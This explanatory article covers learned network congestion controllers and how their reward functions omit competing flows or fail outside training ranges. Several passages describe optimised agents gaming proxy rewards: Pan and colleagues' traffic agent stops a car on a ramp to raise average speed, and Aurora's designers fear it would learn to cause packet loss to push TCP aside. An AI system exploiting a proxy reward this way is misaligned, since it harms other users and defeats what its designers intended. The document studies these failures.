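# Learned network congestion controllers and hidden flaws in their objectives

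## How congestion control works and what it means to misspecify its objective

A congestion controller is the part of a computer's networking software that decides how fast to send data into a network shared with other computers. For decades engineers wrote these controllers by hand, as short rules. Since 2013 researchers have also produced them by optimisation. They define a score that should be high for a good controller, then use a search or training procedure to find the sending rule. Many of these learned controllers scored well, but on a shared link some of them starved neighbouring traffic, some gave up nearly all their own bandwidth, and some stopped working when the link differed from those in training.

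### A shared link and its queue

A *flow* is a stream of packets from a sender to a receiver. Many flows share the same links, and the link whose capacity limits the flows on a path is called the *bottleneck*. APNIC's *Congestion control algorithms are not fair* (2022), a post on the Asia-Pacific address registry's blog, explains that the Internet carries far too many flows for a central authority to divide that capacity. The endpoints divide it by each adjusting their own sending rate.

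When packets reach the bottleneck faster than it can forward them, the router there stores the surplus in a buffer. Every packet that joins this queue has to wait, whichever flow it belongs to, and once the buffer is full the router drops new arrivals. Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, plotted throughput against load and marked two points on the curve. Throughput rises with load up to the "knee", beyond which extra load mostly adds delay. The "cliff" is at a higher load, where buffers overflow and throughput can collapse.

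In October 1986, congestion on the Internet cut throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson and Karels (1988) traced much of the trouble to the senders' software, which retransmitted packets that were late but not lost and so added to the load on an overloaded network.

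A sender cannot inspect the queue, so it must use the receiver's acknowledgements to work out how fast its data is arriving, how long the round trip takes and which packets were lost. The *round-trip time* (RTT) is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement, and the *base RTT* is its value when the queues are empty. The *bandwidth-delay product* (BDP) is the bottleneck capacity multiplied by the base RTT, which is the amount of data that fills the path without queueing. With a capacity of 100 megabits per second (Mbps) and a base RTT of 40 milliseconds, the BDP is 500 kilobytes.

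Most senders limit their sending with a *congestion window*, the amount of unacknowledged data they may have in the network. On the path just described, a lone sender with a window of 500 kilobytes keeps the link busy and the queue empty. With a window of 750 kilobytes, the extra 250 sit in the buffer and add 20 milliseconds to every round trip. Each acknowledgement lets the sender replace a packet that has left the network, so the queue never drains unless the sender shrinks its window, as Jacobson and Karels noted. A buffer smaller than 250 kilobytes, or 0.5 BDP in the unit engineers use for buffer sizes, would overflow.

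A sender can infer only part of the network's state from these signals. A packet may be lost because a buffer was full or because the packet was damaged. Jacobson and Karels could treat loss as a sign of congestion because damage affected well under 1% of packets on most paths at the time. The absence of loss is even less informative, because a sender may see no loss whether it is using its fair share or a tenth of it. A sender therefore has to keep increasing its rate to find the limit. If two flows share a link equally and one ends, half the capacity is unused until the other flow speeds up. Ordinary acknowledgements don't include the number of competing flows or their sending rates. Jacobson and Karels concluded that endpoints could keep the total load within capacity but could not guarantee fair shares, because only the routers have the information needed to do that.

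### Additive increase with multiplicative decrease

Under favourable conditions, endpoint rules can still drift toward equal shares. The rule that Jacobson and Karels put into TCP, the Internet's main transport protocol, adds about one packet to the window per round trip while nothing goes missing and halves the window on a loss. Chiu and Jain analysed the family of rules to which it belongs. In their model each user's load $x_i$ changes in steps,

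$$x_i(t+1) = a + b\,x_i(t),$$

with one pair of constants for "the link has room" and another for "the link is overloaded". Additive increase means $a > 0$ and $b = 1$. Multiplicative decrease means $a = 0$ and $b < 1$.

Suppose two flows fill a 100 Mbps link at 80 and 20 Mbps. When the link overloads, both halve their rates, to 40 and 10, which shrinks the gap between them from 60 to 30. Both then increase at the same pace until the link is full again, at 65 and 35. Equal increases don't change the gap, but each overload halves it, so after ten overloads it is below 0.1 Mbps. The gap would stay at 60 if both flows instead subtracted a fixed amount on overload, and the ratio would stay at four to one if they multiplied their rates by a common factor for both increases and decreases. Chiu and Jain proved that a linear rule that uses no knowledge of the other users reaches both full use and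 equal shares only if the decrease is multiplicative and the increase has an additive part.

The proof assumes that every user gets the same signal at the same moment, which Gorinsky and Vin (2002) call unrealistic in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*. Jacobson and Karels's own measurements support this criticism and show that unequal sharing predates learned controllers. In their test of the new rule, four simultaneous transfers shared one 25-kilobyte-per-second link. Two got 8 kilobytes per second and two got 4.5, because some receivers sent acknowledgements more promptly than others.

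Two later hand-designed controllers are the usual baselines. *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, by Xu, Ha and colleagues, specifies one of them, Cubic, which is the default in Linux, Windows and Apple systems. When Cubic detects a loss, it cuts its window to 0.7 of the old size. It then grows the window as a cubic function of the time since that loss, quickly at first, very slowly near the size at which the loss occurred, then quickly again if there is no new loss. A growing queue alone does not slow Cubic, so it tends to fill whatever buffer is available. On fast links, a Cubic flow's throughput is by design inversely proportional to its RTT, which favours short paths.

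Google's BBR tracks the highest recent delivery rate and the lowest round-trip time of the past ten seconds, and multiplies them to estimate the path's bandwidth-delay product. It uses these estimates to set its sending rate and window. *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026) motivates this design by noting that Cubic needs more than 40 seconds between losses to sustain 10 gigabits per second over a 100-millisecond path. BBR is not trained, so its unfairness to Cubic, which emerged after deployment, did not come from a training procedure.

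### Measuring who got what

Take two flows on a 100 Mbps bottleneck, each able to use all of it. Flow A gets 90 Mbps and flow B gets 10. Their *goodput*, the rate at which useful data reaches the receiver, stands in a ratio of 9. *Jain's index*, the commonest summary of how evenly $N$ flows share, is

$$J = \frac{(\sum x_i)^2}{N \sum x_i^2} = \frac{(90+10)^2}{2\,(90^2+10^2)} = 0.61.$$

It runs from $1/N$, when one flow takes everything, to 1, when all get the same.

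Jain's fairness index is the same whether flow A gets 90 Mbps and flow B gets 10, or the reverse. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) argue in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* that the difference matters a great deal when one flow runs a new controller and the other runs the one everybody already uses. If the new controller takes the 90 Mbps, it hurts people who did not choose it, but if it is left with 10, the only person worse off is the one who chose it. Ware and colleagues propose measuring *harm*, the fraction of its solo performance that a flow loses when a competitor is present. If a flow's performance is $x$ alone and $y$ with a competitor, its harm is $(x-y)/x$. Flow B would get 100 Mbps alone but gets 10 alongside A, so its harm is 0.9.

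For quantities where less is better, the formula becomes $(y-x)/y$. If a video call's latency rises from 40 to 50 milliseconds when a flatmate starts a file transfer, the latency harm is 0.2, which no index of bandwidth shares would measure. Harm also accounts for a flow's own limits. If B could reach only 10 Mbps on an empty link, the harm to B is zero, but Jain's index is still 0.61.

Some harm is unavoidable, because two greedy flows that share a link equally each get only half their solo rate. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore subtract the harm expected under equal sharing and call the remainder *relative harm* in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*. For B that is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and for A it is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Zero means an equal share. They also show two experiments, each with three BBR flows against one Cubic flow. Jain's index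 is 0.8 in both, but the relative harm to Cubic is −0.2 in one and 0.2 in the other. By their formula, the Cubic flow got about 45% of its solo rate in the first and about 5% in the second.

Under an older criterion, *TCP-friendliness*, a new flow should take no more bandwidth than a standard TCP flow, nowadays usually Cubic, would take in its place. In a 2019 paper, Ware and colleagues criticise versions of this criterion that oblige new controllers to copy an old one, including its faults. They would accept a new controller that does Cubic flows no more harm than Cubic flows do each other. The IETF, the Internet's standards body, has moved in the same direction. In its 2025 guidance, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, edited by Duke and Fairhurst, it asks for evaluation against standard controllers and counts added delay and loss as harm, but does not require strict friendliness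 to Cubic.

Zapletal and Kuipers (2023), in *Slowdown as a Metric for Congestion Control Fairness*, found that rate unfairness by itself did not slow flows down, and conclude that it is not a problem per se. This is a good reason not to be alarmed by a rate ratio of 1.5, but it is less reassuring when a long transfer gets a twentieth of the link for as long as its competitor runs.

### Controllers found by optimisation

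A learned controller runs in a loop. At short intervals, often about once per RTT, it collects *observations* such as the recent delivery rate, the RTT compared with the lowest RTT so far, and the loss rate. It uses these to compute an *action*, such as "multiply the window by 1.1". The action affects the network, and during training a program then computes the *reward*, typically a number that rises with throughput and falls with delay and loss. In reinforcement learning, the most common method, the training procedure adjusts the controller's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed and the controller runs without a reward calculation.

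PCC Vivace has no training phase. It tries slightly different rates on the live connection and moves toward whichever earned more reward. Sage learned from recorded traces of existing controllers. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) reports that implementations vary widely, from pure simulation models to patches for the Linux kernel.

Designers state what they want in four places, and only one of them looks like an objective.

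The most obvious place to misspecify the objective is the reward. If the reward contains only a flow's own throughput, delay and loss, it has no term for the other flows sharing the link.

The training range is the span of bandwidths, RTTs, buffer sizes and numbers of flows that a controller is trained on. Astraea's designers trained their controller on base RTTs from 10 to 140 milliseconds, so the training did not specify what they wanted it to do on a 200-millisecond path.

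Designers also express their intent through the choice of observations, because a controller cannot act on a difference it cannot detect. For example, a flow that starts while another flow is keeping a queue in the buffer may never measure the true base RTT. If the training simulator uses the true value to penalize queueing delay, it penalizes the controller for something the controller cannot observe.

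The last place a flaw can enter is the choice of other senders present in training. A controller that trains alone never encounters a situation where taking more bandwidth leaves less for another sender. One that trains only against copies of itself may learn a way of sharing that works because the copies back off in response to the same signals, whereas Cubic responds to different ones. Sage addresses this by devoting one of its two sets of training traces to examples of TCP-friendly behaviour.

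### A wrong objective or a failure to generalise

A learned controller may behave badly on a link because its reward favours that behaviour, or because the controller scores poorly on a sound reward under unfamiliar conditions. The two problems have different remedies, so it helps to know which one has occurred.

*Objective misspecification* is a gap between what the designers wanted and what the reward measures during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general idea in terms of rankings. If $r^*$ represents what the designers want and $\tilde r$ is the reward they use, the reward is misspecified whenever $\tilde r$ fails to preserve the order in which $r^*$ ranks behaviours.

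Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied gaps between reward and true objective by deliberately building nine examples, several in a road traffic simulator. In one, the true objective was a short average commute, but the reward was high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but it lengthened the average commute because the stopped car made no progress. In five of the nine cases, optimising the reward lowered the true objective, even though the two were positively correlated in most cases.

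Pan and colleagues sort the errors into three kinds, and each has a counterpart on a network link. *Misweighting* assigns the wrong relative importance to the right quantities, as when a reward counts throughput too heavily against delay. An *ontological* error uses a different quantity in place of the one that matters. Penalising packet loss instead of queueing delay would be an ontological error, since a deep buffer can hold a long queue without losing a packet. A *scope* error measures the right quantity over too small a domain. Their example is a city that monitors speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion into the side streets. On a shared link, a reward computed from one flow's statistics has the same defect because it leaves out the effect on other flows.

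*Generalisation failure* occurs when a controller that does well inside its training range behaves poorly outside it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an example in a simulated 3D world. An agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it had an expert partner to follow. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and collected repeated penalties, even though the reward was correct throughout. Shah and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish it from loss of competence, as when the agent got stuck after they flipped its view upside down. The two are hard to tell apart from a congestion controller's trace of window sizes, so "generalisation failure" here covers both.

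Another of their experiments shows that the range of situations in training can affect what agents learn to pursue, even when the reward is the same. Agents in a small grid world collected apples, and also shields against monsters. Those trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Those trained on 100-step episodes, which included monster-free stretches, went back to collecting apples.

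Machine-learning researchers call the underlying problem *underspecification*, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues examine in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Training can produce many models that score alike under the training conditions but perform differently elsewhere, and which one it produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random starting weights. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deliberately produces such sets of models and concludes that, without further assumptions, validation inside the training domain is not a reliable way to choose a model for use outside it.

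To distinguish the two explanations, one can measure the reward in the new setting for both the bad behaviour and the behaviour the designers would have preferred. If the bad behaviour scores higher, the objective is misspecified. Suppose the reward is a flow's own throughput in Mbps minus the queueing delay in milliseconds, and the flow competes with a Cubic flow that keeps the delay at 20 milliseconds regardless. Taking 90 Mbps scores 70, while taking a fair 50 Mbps scores 30, so a better training algorithm would only make the behaviour worse. Astraea fits the other explanation, a failure to generalize beyond training. Its reward includes fairness, and Mazilu and colleagues found that it shares well at the RTTs it was trained on but becomes less fair from 160 milliseconds upward. The uneven split at those longer RTTs would lower the fairness part of its reward.

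The test does not always separate misspecification from generalisation failure. Suppose a controller's reward includes Jain's index, but the controller trains alone. With one flow the index is always 1, so the fairness term doesn't affect what the controller learns. If the controller later hogs a shared link, the reward formula ranks that behaviour low, which suggests a generalisation failure. But the reward as evaluated in training measured nothing about sharing, which fits the definition of misspecification. Both labels apply, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can occur together. For such a controller, identifying where the specification went wrong, here the missing competitors, is more useful than arguing over the label.

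Few fields allow such a direct test of whether an objective is misspecified. Pan and colleagues mention recommender systems, where the true aim is users' well-being but engineers use watch time because well-being is hard to measure. On a network link, most of what designers want can be measured as throughput, delay and packet loss. Researchers can log these for each flow and recompute a reward from the logs afterwards. They can also replay the conditions by *emulation*, which runs real network software over artificial links with set bandwidth, delay and buffers. Mazilu and colleagues analysed 6,270 flows over 404 hours this way and published their code and data. They ran every experiment five times because a learned controller's behaviour varies between runs on a real operating system. An exact replay is impossible on the live Internet, where the routes and competing traffic are largely unknown.

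Mazilu and colleagues point out that the experiments behind several learned controllers, including Aurora and Orca, used a single flow on a single path. Such an experiment shows how well a controller fills an empty link, but even the most detailed log of it cannot reveal a flaw in how the controller shares a link with other flows.

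## The reward functions of learned controllers and what they leave out

Between 2013 and 2023 researchers published six learned controllers whose rewards differ in whose performance they count. Remy's reward adds up a score for every sender on the link. PCC Allegro, PCC Vivace, Aurora and Orca each compute the reward from one flow's own statistics. Sage's reward also scores one flow at a time, but part of it depends on how evenly that flow shares a link with Cubic. These differences don't sort the designs into considerate and selfish ones, because two of the one-flow rewards push competing senders toward equal rates, and Remy's all-sender reward doesn't account for senders that run a different controller.

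### Remy and the sum over senders

Remy, introduced by Winstein and Balakrishnan in *TCP ex Machina* (2013), is a program that produces congestion controllers. The designer gives Remy a network model, a traffic model and an objective. After a few hours of computation, it returns a table of rules that senders follow without further learning.

Each flow in a simulated network earns the score

$$U_\alpha(x) - \delta\,U_\beta(y), \qquad U_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

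where $x$ is the flow's average throughput while it has data to send, $y$ is its average round-trip delay, and $\delta$ is the weight on delay relative to throughput. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much the score favours even allocations of throughput and delay. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula becomes a logarithm, so the three general-purpose controllers in the paper maximise

$$\log(\text{throughput}) - \delta \log(\text{delay}),$$

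with $\delta$ set to 0.1, 1 or 10. Remy adds this score over all the senders, and the total is the reward.

The logarithm makes a large difference to how the reward ranks allocations. Suppose two flows fill a 100 Mbps link, and delay and loss are the same however they divide it. With $\alpha = 0$, the throughput part of the reward is total throughput, so a 50/50 split and a 90/10 split both score 100. With natural logarithms, the even split scores $\ln 50 + \ln 50 = 7.82$ and the uneven one $\ln 90 + \ln 10 = 6.80$. Two flows at 30 Mbps each also score 6.80, so an even split can leave up to 40% of the link idle and still score at least as well as the 90/10 split.

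The logarithm favours an even split only when it is summed over all flows. If each flow maximised the logarithm of its own throughput, the flow that went from 50 to 90 Mbps would gain 0.59, and its reward would not include the other flow's loss of 1.61.

Delay creates a similar problem. Suppose ten flows share a link at 10 Mbps each, and each flow's reward is its throughput in Mbps minus its queueing delay in milliseconds. One flow increases its rate to 19 Mbps, taking 1 Mbps from each of the others, and the longer queue adds 5 milliseconds of delay for every flow. The faster flow's reward rises by 4, while each of the other nine flows' rewards falls by 6. The total reward falls by 50, but the faster flow's own reward still rises because it includes all of that flow's extra throughput and only a tenth of the delay added across the ten flows.

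Winstein and Balakrishnan argue that if each endpoint wants throughput and decides rationally for itself, sending another packet is always in its interest, and the outcome is congestion collapse. They therefore search for the best algorithm on the assumption that every endpoint will run it, an idea they take from Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality". Whenever Remy tries a change to a rule, it gives the changed rule to all the senders at once. If the new rule is greedier, each sender competes with equally greedy neighbours, and the whole group's score falls. In a 2014 slide deck, also titled *TCP ex Machina*, Winstein, Sivaraman and colleagues state the same assumption in a footnote to the decision to send a packet.

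The sender keeps three statistics: a moving average of the time between acknowledgements, a moving average of the time between sending the packets they acknowledge, and the ratio of the latest RTT to the lowest so far. Each rule covers a range of these statistics and specifies how to scale the window, how much to add to it, and the minimum gap between packets. Winstein and Balakrishnan left out packet loss because they expected a good controller to cause few losses, since its reward already discourages long queues, and because they wanted it to ignore losses not caused by congestion. They also withheld the RTT itself so that the controller could not learn different behaviour for different path lengths.

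Remy begins with a single rule that covers every situation. It simulates the senders, finds the rule they use most, tries about 100 changes to that rule's action and keeps the best one. From time to time it splits the most-used rule into eight, which makes the rule table more detailed for the situations senders encounter most. The general-purpose controllers had 162 to 204 rules each. In the design model, up to 16 senders switched on and off on links of 10 to 20 Mbps with RTTs of 100 to 200 milliseconds. The buffers were unlimited, so no packets were lost to overflow.

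On the project's website, Winstein and Balakrishnan claim "greater fairness" than the most sophisticated human-designed schemes. The paper's evidence for this comes mostly from simulations in which all the senders run the same Remy controller. But they also tested one Remy flow against one flow of Cubic or of Compound, another hand-designed TCP controller. For this test they built a version of Remy whose design model included RTTs of up to 10 seconds, to prepare it for a competitor that fills the buffer. When the senders' pauses between transfers averaged 200 milliseconds, Remy got 2.12 Mbps and Compound 1.79. When the pauses averaged 10 milliseconds, Remy got 2.28 Mbps and Compound 3.9.

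Winstein and Balakrishnan thought that a controller designed with more aggressive competitors in mind might close this gap. Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues pursued the idea a year later in *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, where TCP squeezed out a controller designed without TCP in mind. Remy's reward therefore covers only the other flows in its design model, as Winstein and Balakrishnan knew from the start. They also wrote that the objective is a quantitative design goal and does not precisely represent what users want.

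### PCC Allegro and PCC Vivace

Performance-oriented Congestion Control, or PCC, instead gives each sender its own reward. *PCC* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2015) presented the first version, later named Allegro. An Allegro sender has no training phase and learns on the live connection, alongside whatever other traffic is present.

The sender divides time into intervals of about two RTTs and holds its rate steady within each one. It uses the acknowledgements to calculate the throughput, loss rate and latency for the interval, and combines them into a utility, PCC's name for the reward. To choose its next rate, the sender runs four trials in random order, grouped into two pairs that each test one rate slightly above the current rate and one slightly below. It changes its rate only if the same direction gives higher utility in both pairs. The trial rates differ from the current rate by 1% at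 first, and by up to 5% if the results stay inconclusive.

Allegro's default utility for sender $i$ is

$$u_i = T_i \cdot S_\alpha(L_i - 0.05) - x_i L_i, \qquad S_\alpha(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha y}}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the sending rate, $L_i$ the fraction of data lost, and $T_i = x_i(1-L_i)$ the throughput. With $\alpha = 100$, the function $S_\alpha$ falls smoothly from close to 1 when there is no loss to exactly one half at 5% loss and close to 0 at 10%. Dong, Li and colleagues started from the simpler $T_i - x_i L_i$ but found that the loss rate would approach 50% as the number of competing senders grew, so they added $S_\alpha$, which caps the loss rate at about 5%.

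The formula doesn't include any other flow's throughput, but it discourages hogging when all the senders use it, because the loss penalty is multiplied by the sender's own rate. Suppose flow A sends at 91 Mbps and flow B at 11 Mbps into a 100 Mbps link with a full buffer, and both lose the same fraction of their packets. With $\alpha = 100$, A's utility is 86.6 if it slows to 90 Mbps and 76.8 if it speeds up to 92, so it slows down. B's utility is 9.6 if it slows to 10 Mbps and 10.0 if it speeds up to 12, so it speeds up.

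Suppose flow A sends about 90 Mbps and flow B about a tenth as much. An extra 2 Mbps from either flow raises the loss rate by the same amount. The higher loss rate applies to all of A's traffic, which outweighs A's small gain in throughput, while B has much less traffic for it to affect. Dong, Li and colleagues explain their design with a similar 90/10 example and prove that under this utility function the senders have a single stable outcome, with equal rates.

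That argument holds only if the other senders respond in the same way, and Cubic does not. The Allegro paper says that the default utility "is not TCP friendly". In its tests, one Allegro flow was about as aggressive as 13 parallel TCP connections, the number that Internet Explorer 11 opened by default. The paper takes this as a sign that Allegro was unlikely to make matters dramatically worse for TCP on the public Internet. The comparison describes existing practice fairly, but it is a low standard for a new design. The paper's safer proposal is to use Allegro where one owner controls the whole network or where the network isolates users from each other.

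They also tested a second utility function that accounts for latency, running one Allegro flow against one Cubic flow at nine combinations of bandwidth and RTT. At the milder of two settings, the Cubic flow did better beside Allegro than beside another Cubic flow in eight of the nine combinations. The buffer was always 1 BDP, and they called the result only a first step.

The default utility also has no delay term, which matters even when a flow has the link to itself. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is an ontological error, because the utility uses packet loss as a proxy for queueing delay.

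Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018) addressed the delay problem in *PCC Vivace*. Their utility is

$$u_i = x_i^{\,t} - b\,x_i\,\frac{d(RTT_i)}{dT} - c\,x_i L_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the sending rate in Mbps, $L_i$ the loss rate, and $d(RTT_i)/dT$ the rate at which the RTT rises or falls during an interval. The default constants are $t = 0.9$, $b = 900$ and $c = 11.35$. The exponent below 1 gives diminishing returns to a higher rate, and both penalties grow with the sender's own rate, as in Allegro. The authors prove that senders sharing this utility converge to equal rates.

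Vivace tries rates 5% above and 5% below the current one on the live connection, estimates the slope of the utility from the two results, and changes its rate in the direction that increases utility. It takes larger steps, up to a limit, when the slope is steep and when several decisions in a row go the same way. Allegro uses only the direction, so it adjusts slowly when its rate is far from the best one.

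The utility function penalises the change in RTT rather than its level because a sender has to judge each interval separately. If a lone sender transmits at twice the link's capacity and then tries a slightly lower rate that is still too high, the queue keeps growing, so latency is higher in the second interval even though slowing down was right. But the RTT rises more slowly in that interval, so the utility function correctly rewards the lower rate.

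This choice also determines how Vivace behaves next to Cubic. If many Cubic flows keep the buffer full, the RTT hardly changes, the delay term is close to zero, and loss is the only congestion signal Vivace responds to. Vivace is deliberately designed to respond to latency only when its own rate can affect it, because Cubic tends to starve controllers that always slow down when a queue forms. The drawback is that the formula doesn't penalize a long but steady queue.

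The constants also depend on assumptions about the network. The coefficient $b$ is set so that, in theory, up to 1,000 senders on a 1,000 Mbps link would cause no lasting queue. The coefficient $c$ is set to tolerate 5% random loss, using the formula $c = t\,C^{\,t-1}/p$, where $C$ is the link's capacity and $p$ the tolerated loss rate. The value 11.35 fits a 100 Mbps link, but on a 1,000 Mbps link it tolerates only about 4% loss. A fixed reward can therefore encode slightly different preferences on different links. *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild* (2025) later let operators configure this utility's exponent and weights.

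Dong, Meng and colleagues claimed only to have improved friendliness to TCP. They conjectured that no controller driven by loss can both perform consistently well and be fair to TCP, because it would have to leave capacity unused when a TCP flow backs off briefly but claim it quickly when the flow ends. In their emulated tests, Vivace got less bandwidth than competing Cubic flows when there were few of them, and came closer to an even share as their number grew. With $b$ set to zero, which removes delay from the reward, it took about five times as much bandwidth as the average Cubic flow on a link with a 2 BDP buffer.

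### Aurora and the reward for one flow

Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) kept PCC's intervals but replaced its live trials with a trained neural network. They describe the result, Aurora, in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*. Its reward is

$$10 \times \text{throughput} - 1000 \times \text{latency} - 2000 \times \text{loss},$$

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds, and loss as the fraction of packets sent but not acknowledged. All three quantities belong to the flow that the network controls.

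Aurora takes three statistics from each recent interval as input: the slope of the latency, the ratio of the current latency to the lowest so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. Jay and colleagues avoided absolute values such as latency in milliseconds so that the controller would also work on links unlike those in training. A small neural network, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, raises or lowers the sending rate by a percentage.

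Aurora was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator of a few hundred lines of Python. Each simulated link had one sender, a capacity of 100 to 500 packets per second (1.2 to 6 Mbps), a latency of 50 to 500 milliseconds, a buffer of 2 to 2,981 packets, and random loss of up to 5%. Aurora did well in most of the later sensitivity tests, which went far outside these ranges, up to 128 Mbps, but those tests also used a single sender on a single link.

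Aurora's reward, like Allegro's, favours throughput and penalises loss, but it does not multiply the loss penalty by the flow's sending rate. In the earlier example, flows A and B send at 91 and 11 Mbps into a full 100 Mbps link. The buffer stays full, so latency does not change. Under Aurora's formula, if A sends at 92 Mbps instead of 90, it gains about 176 points for throughput and loses 38 for the extra packet loss. If B sends at 12 Mbps instead of 10, it gains about 1,458 points and loses the same 38. Both flows do better by speeding up, and the added loss penalty is the same for each, so nothing in the reward pushes them toward equal rates.

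The weights also depend heavily on the training range. Jay and colleagues say they chose them to balance throughput and latency on the training links. On the fastest of those links, full use adds 5,000 points to the reward, while filling the largest buffer creates about 6 seconds of latency and subtracts 6,000. A 100 Mbps link carries about 8,300 packets per second, so full use adds about 83,000 points there, while an extra second of latency still subtracts only 1,000. Retraining the controller on such links with the same weights would therefore optimize almost entirely for throughput, although this imbalance doesn't directly change how the finished controller behaves on a fast link.

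Jay and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that Aurora's reward leaves out other flows. They wrote that Aurora has "a significant probability of behaving unfairly in some scenarios" because they had used neither a global objective like Remy's nor an analysis of competing senders like PCC's. They added that Aurora might be unfriendly to TCP, and listed fairness as an unsolved problem.

They warned that if the training simulator included a TCP flow, which is the obvious repair, Aurora might learn to cause occasional packet loss just to make TCP back off and free some capacity. The arithmetic for flows A and B supports the worry. As long as the reward counts only Aurora's own flow, a competing flow in training is a source of extra bandwidth, and a better training algorithm would find better ways of taking it. Training against TCP with the same reward could therefore have been worse than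 training alone, which only left Aurora's behaviour toward other flows unspecified.

### Orca, Sage and borrowed fairness

Soheil Abbasloo, Chen-Yu Yen and Jonathan Chao, the designers of Orca (2020), tried to get sharing from an existing controller. Cubic runs underneath and adjusts the window as acknowledgements arrive. At longer, regular intervals a neural network multiplies Cubic's window by a factor between a quarter and four, and Cubic carries on from there. The network observes the flow's own throughput, loss, delay and window, along with the highest throughput and lowest delay so far. The designers trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

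$$R = \frac{thr - \zeta\, l}{d'} \Big/ \frac{thr_{max}}{d_{min}}.$$

In this formula, $thr$ is the flow's throughput, $l$ is the rate at which it loses data, and $\zeta$ is the weight on loss. The terms $thr_{max}$ and $d_{min}$ are the flow's highest throughput and lowest delay so far. The delay $d'$ equals $d_{min}$ while the measured delay is within a set margin above $d_{min}$, and equals the measured delay beyond that, so a small queue does not lower the reward. Dividing by $thr_{max}/d_{min}$ puts fast and slow links on a common scale with a maximum of about 1, which avoids the problem with Aurora's fixed weights.

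The formula leaves out other flows because Orca relies on its Cubic component for sharing bandwidth. This is partly reasonable, since Cubic flows do share with one another and a controller that mostly follows Cubic should inherit some of that behaviour. But the neural network makes the final adjustment to the window at each of its steps. If it multiplied the window by four after a loss, Cubic's cut to 0.7 of the old window would become an increase to 2.8 times the old window.

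Orca's reward may even encourage a flow to keep more than its fair share of a link. Suppose an Orca flow has had a 100 Mbps link to itself, and then a second flow arrives. With no loss and a short queue, a fair 50 Mbps earns Orca a reward of 0.5, while keeping 90 Mbps earns 0.9. Sharing the link fairly therefore lowers the reward, and the neural network can raise it by taking bandwidth back. Whether a trained Orca does so depends on the conditions it was trained on, and the experiments with Orca, like those with Aurora, used a single flow.

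For Sage (2023), the same three researchers instead recorded existing Linux kernel controllers as they ran over many emulated links, and trained a neural network on the recordings by offline reinforcement learning. This method uses a fixed set of logs to learn which actions led to high reward, and the new controller does not run on a network until training is over. Like Aurora and Orca, Sage observes only its own flow's statistics, such as delivery rate, RTT and loss.

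Sage trains on two sets of recordings with different rewards. In the first set, the recorded flow is alone on the link, and its reward rises with its delivery rate and falls with delay and loss. In the second, it shares the link with Cubic, and its reward depends on how close it comes to a fair share. Of the four one-flow designs after Allegro that have a training phase or live trials, only Sage scores sharing explicitly. Its designers could do this because they had built the links and knew what a fair share was. A sender on the Internet doesn't know its fair share and doesn't need to once training is over, but it does need some sign in its own statistics that a Cubic flow is present.

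Sage's sharing term rewards only an even split with Cubic, and gives no direct guidance about sharing a link with BBR. The recordings also could not include competition between two Sage flows, because they were made before Sage existed. Remy's general-purpose controllers have the opposite gap, because they were trained only against copies of themselves. Astraea, a later controller, includes fairness among its own copies in its reward.

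## What can be proved about sharing a link

The PCC Vivace paper proves that a group of senders can reach equal rates even when each sender's reward counts only its own flow. The proof relies on assumptions about the senders and the link that often fail in real networks. Other researchers have proved that no sender relying on its own measurements can have certain combinations of good properties.

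### Why identical Vivace senders reach equal rates

Dong and colleagues consider $n$ Vivace senders on one bottleneck with a first-in, first-out queue. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of rates at which no sender can raise its utility by changing only its own rate. The argument is easiest to follow without the delay term, on a link with so many senders that it always drops some packets. If the senders' rates add up to $S$ and the capacity is $C$, every sender loses the same fraction $L = 1 - C/S$. At equilibrium, a slightly higher rate must bring sender $i$ as much extra throughput reward as extra loss penalty:

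$$t\,x_i^{\,t-1} = c\left(L + \frac{x_i C}{S^2}\right).$$

Because $t$ is below 1, the left side falls as $x_i$ grows while the right side rises, so only one value of $x_i$ makes them equal. All the other quantities are the same for every sender, so every sender has the same rate.

The senders also have to reach the equilibrium. Dong and colleagues show that Vivace's utilities belong to a class known in game theory as *socially concave*. Senders with such utilities converge to the equilibrium if each follows a "no-regret" rule, meaning that in the long run it does at least as well as the best fixed rate would have done. The rule in the proof adjusts the sending rate in ever smaller steps, which would make a real sender slow to react when another flow started or stopped. The working version of Vivace therefore uses a different step rule, so the theorem applies only to an idealised version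 of the algorithm.

The same analysis quantifies the loss that senders cause by tolerating random loss. If each sender is built to ignore random loss of up to 5%, and the throughput term is nearly linear, 100 competing senders settle at a loss rate of about 4%. The rate approaches 5% as the number of senders grows.

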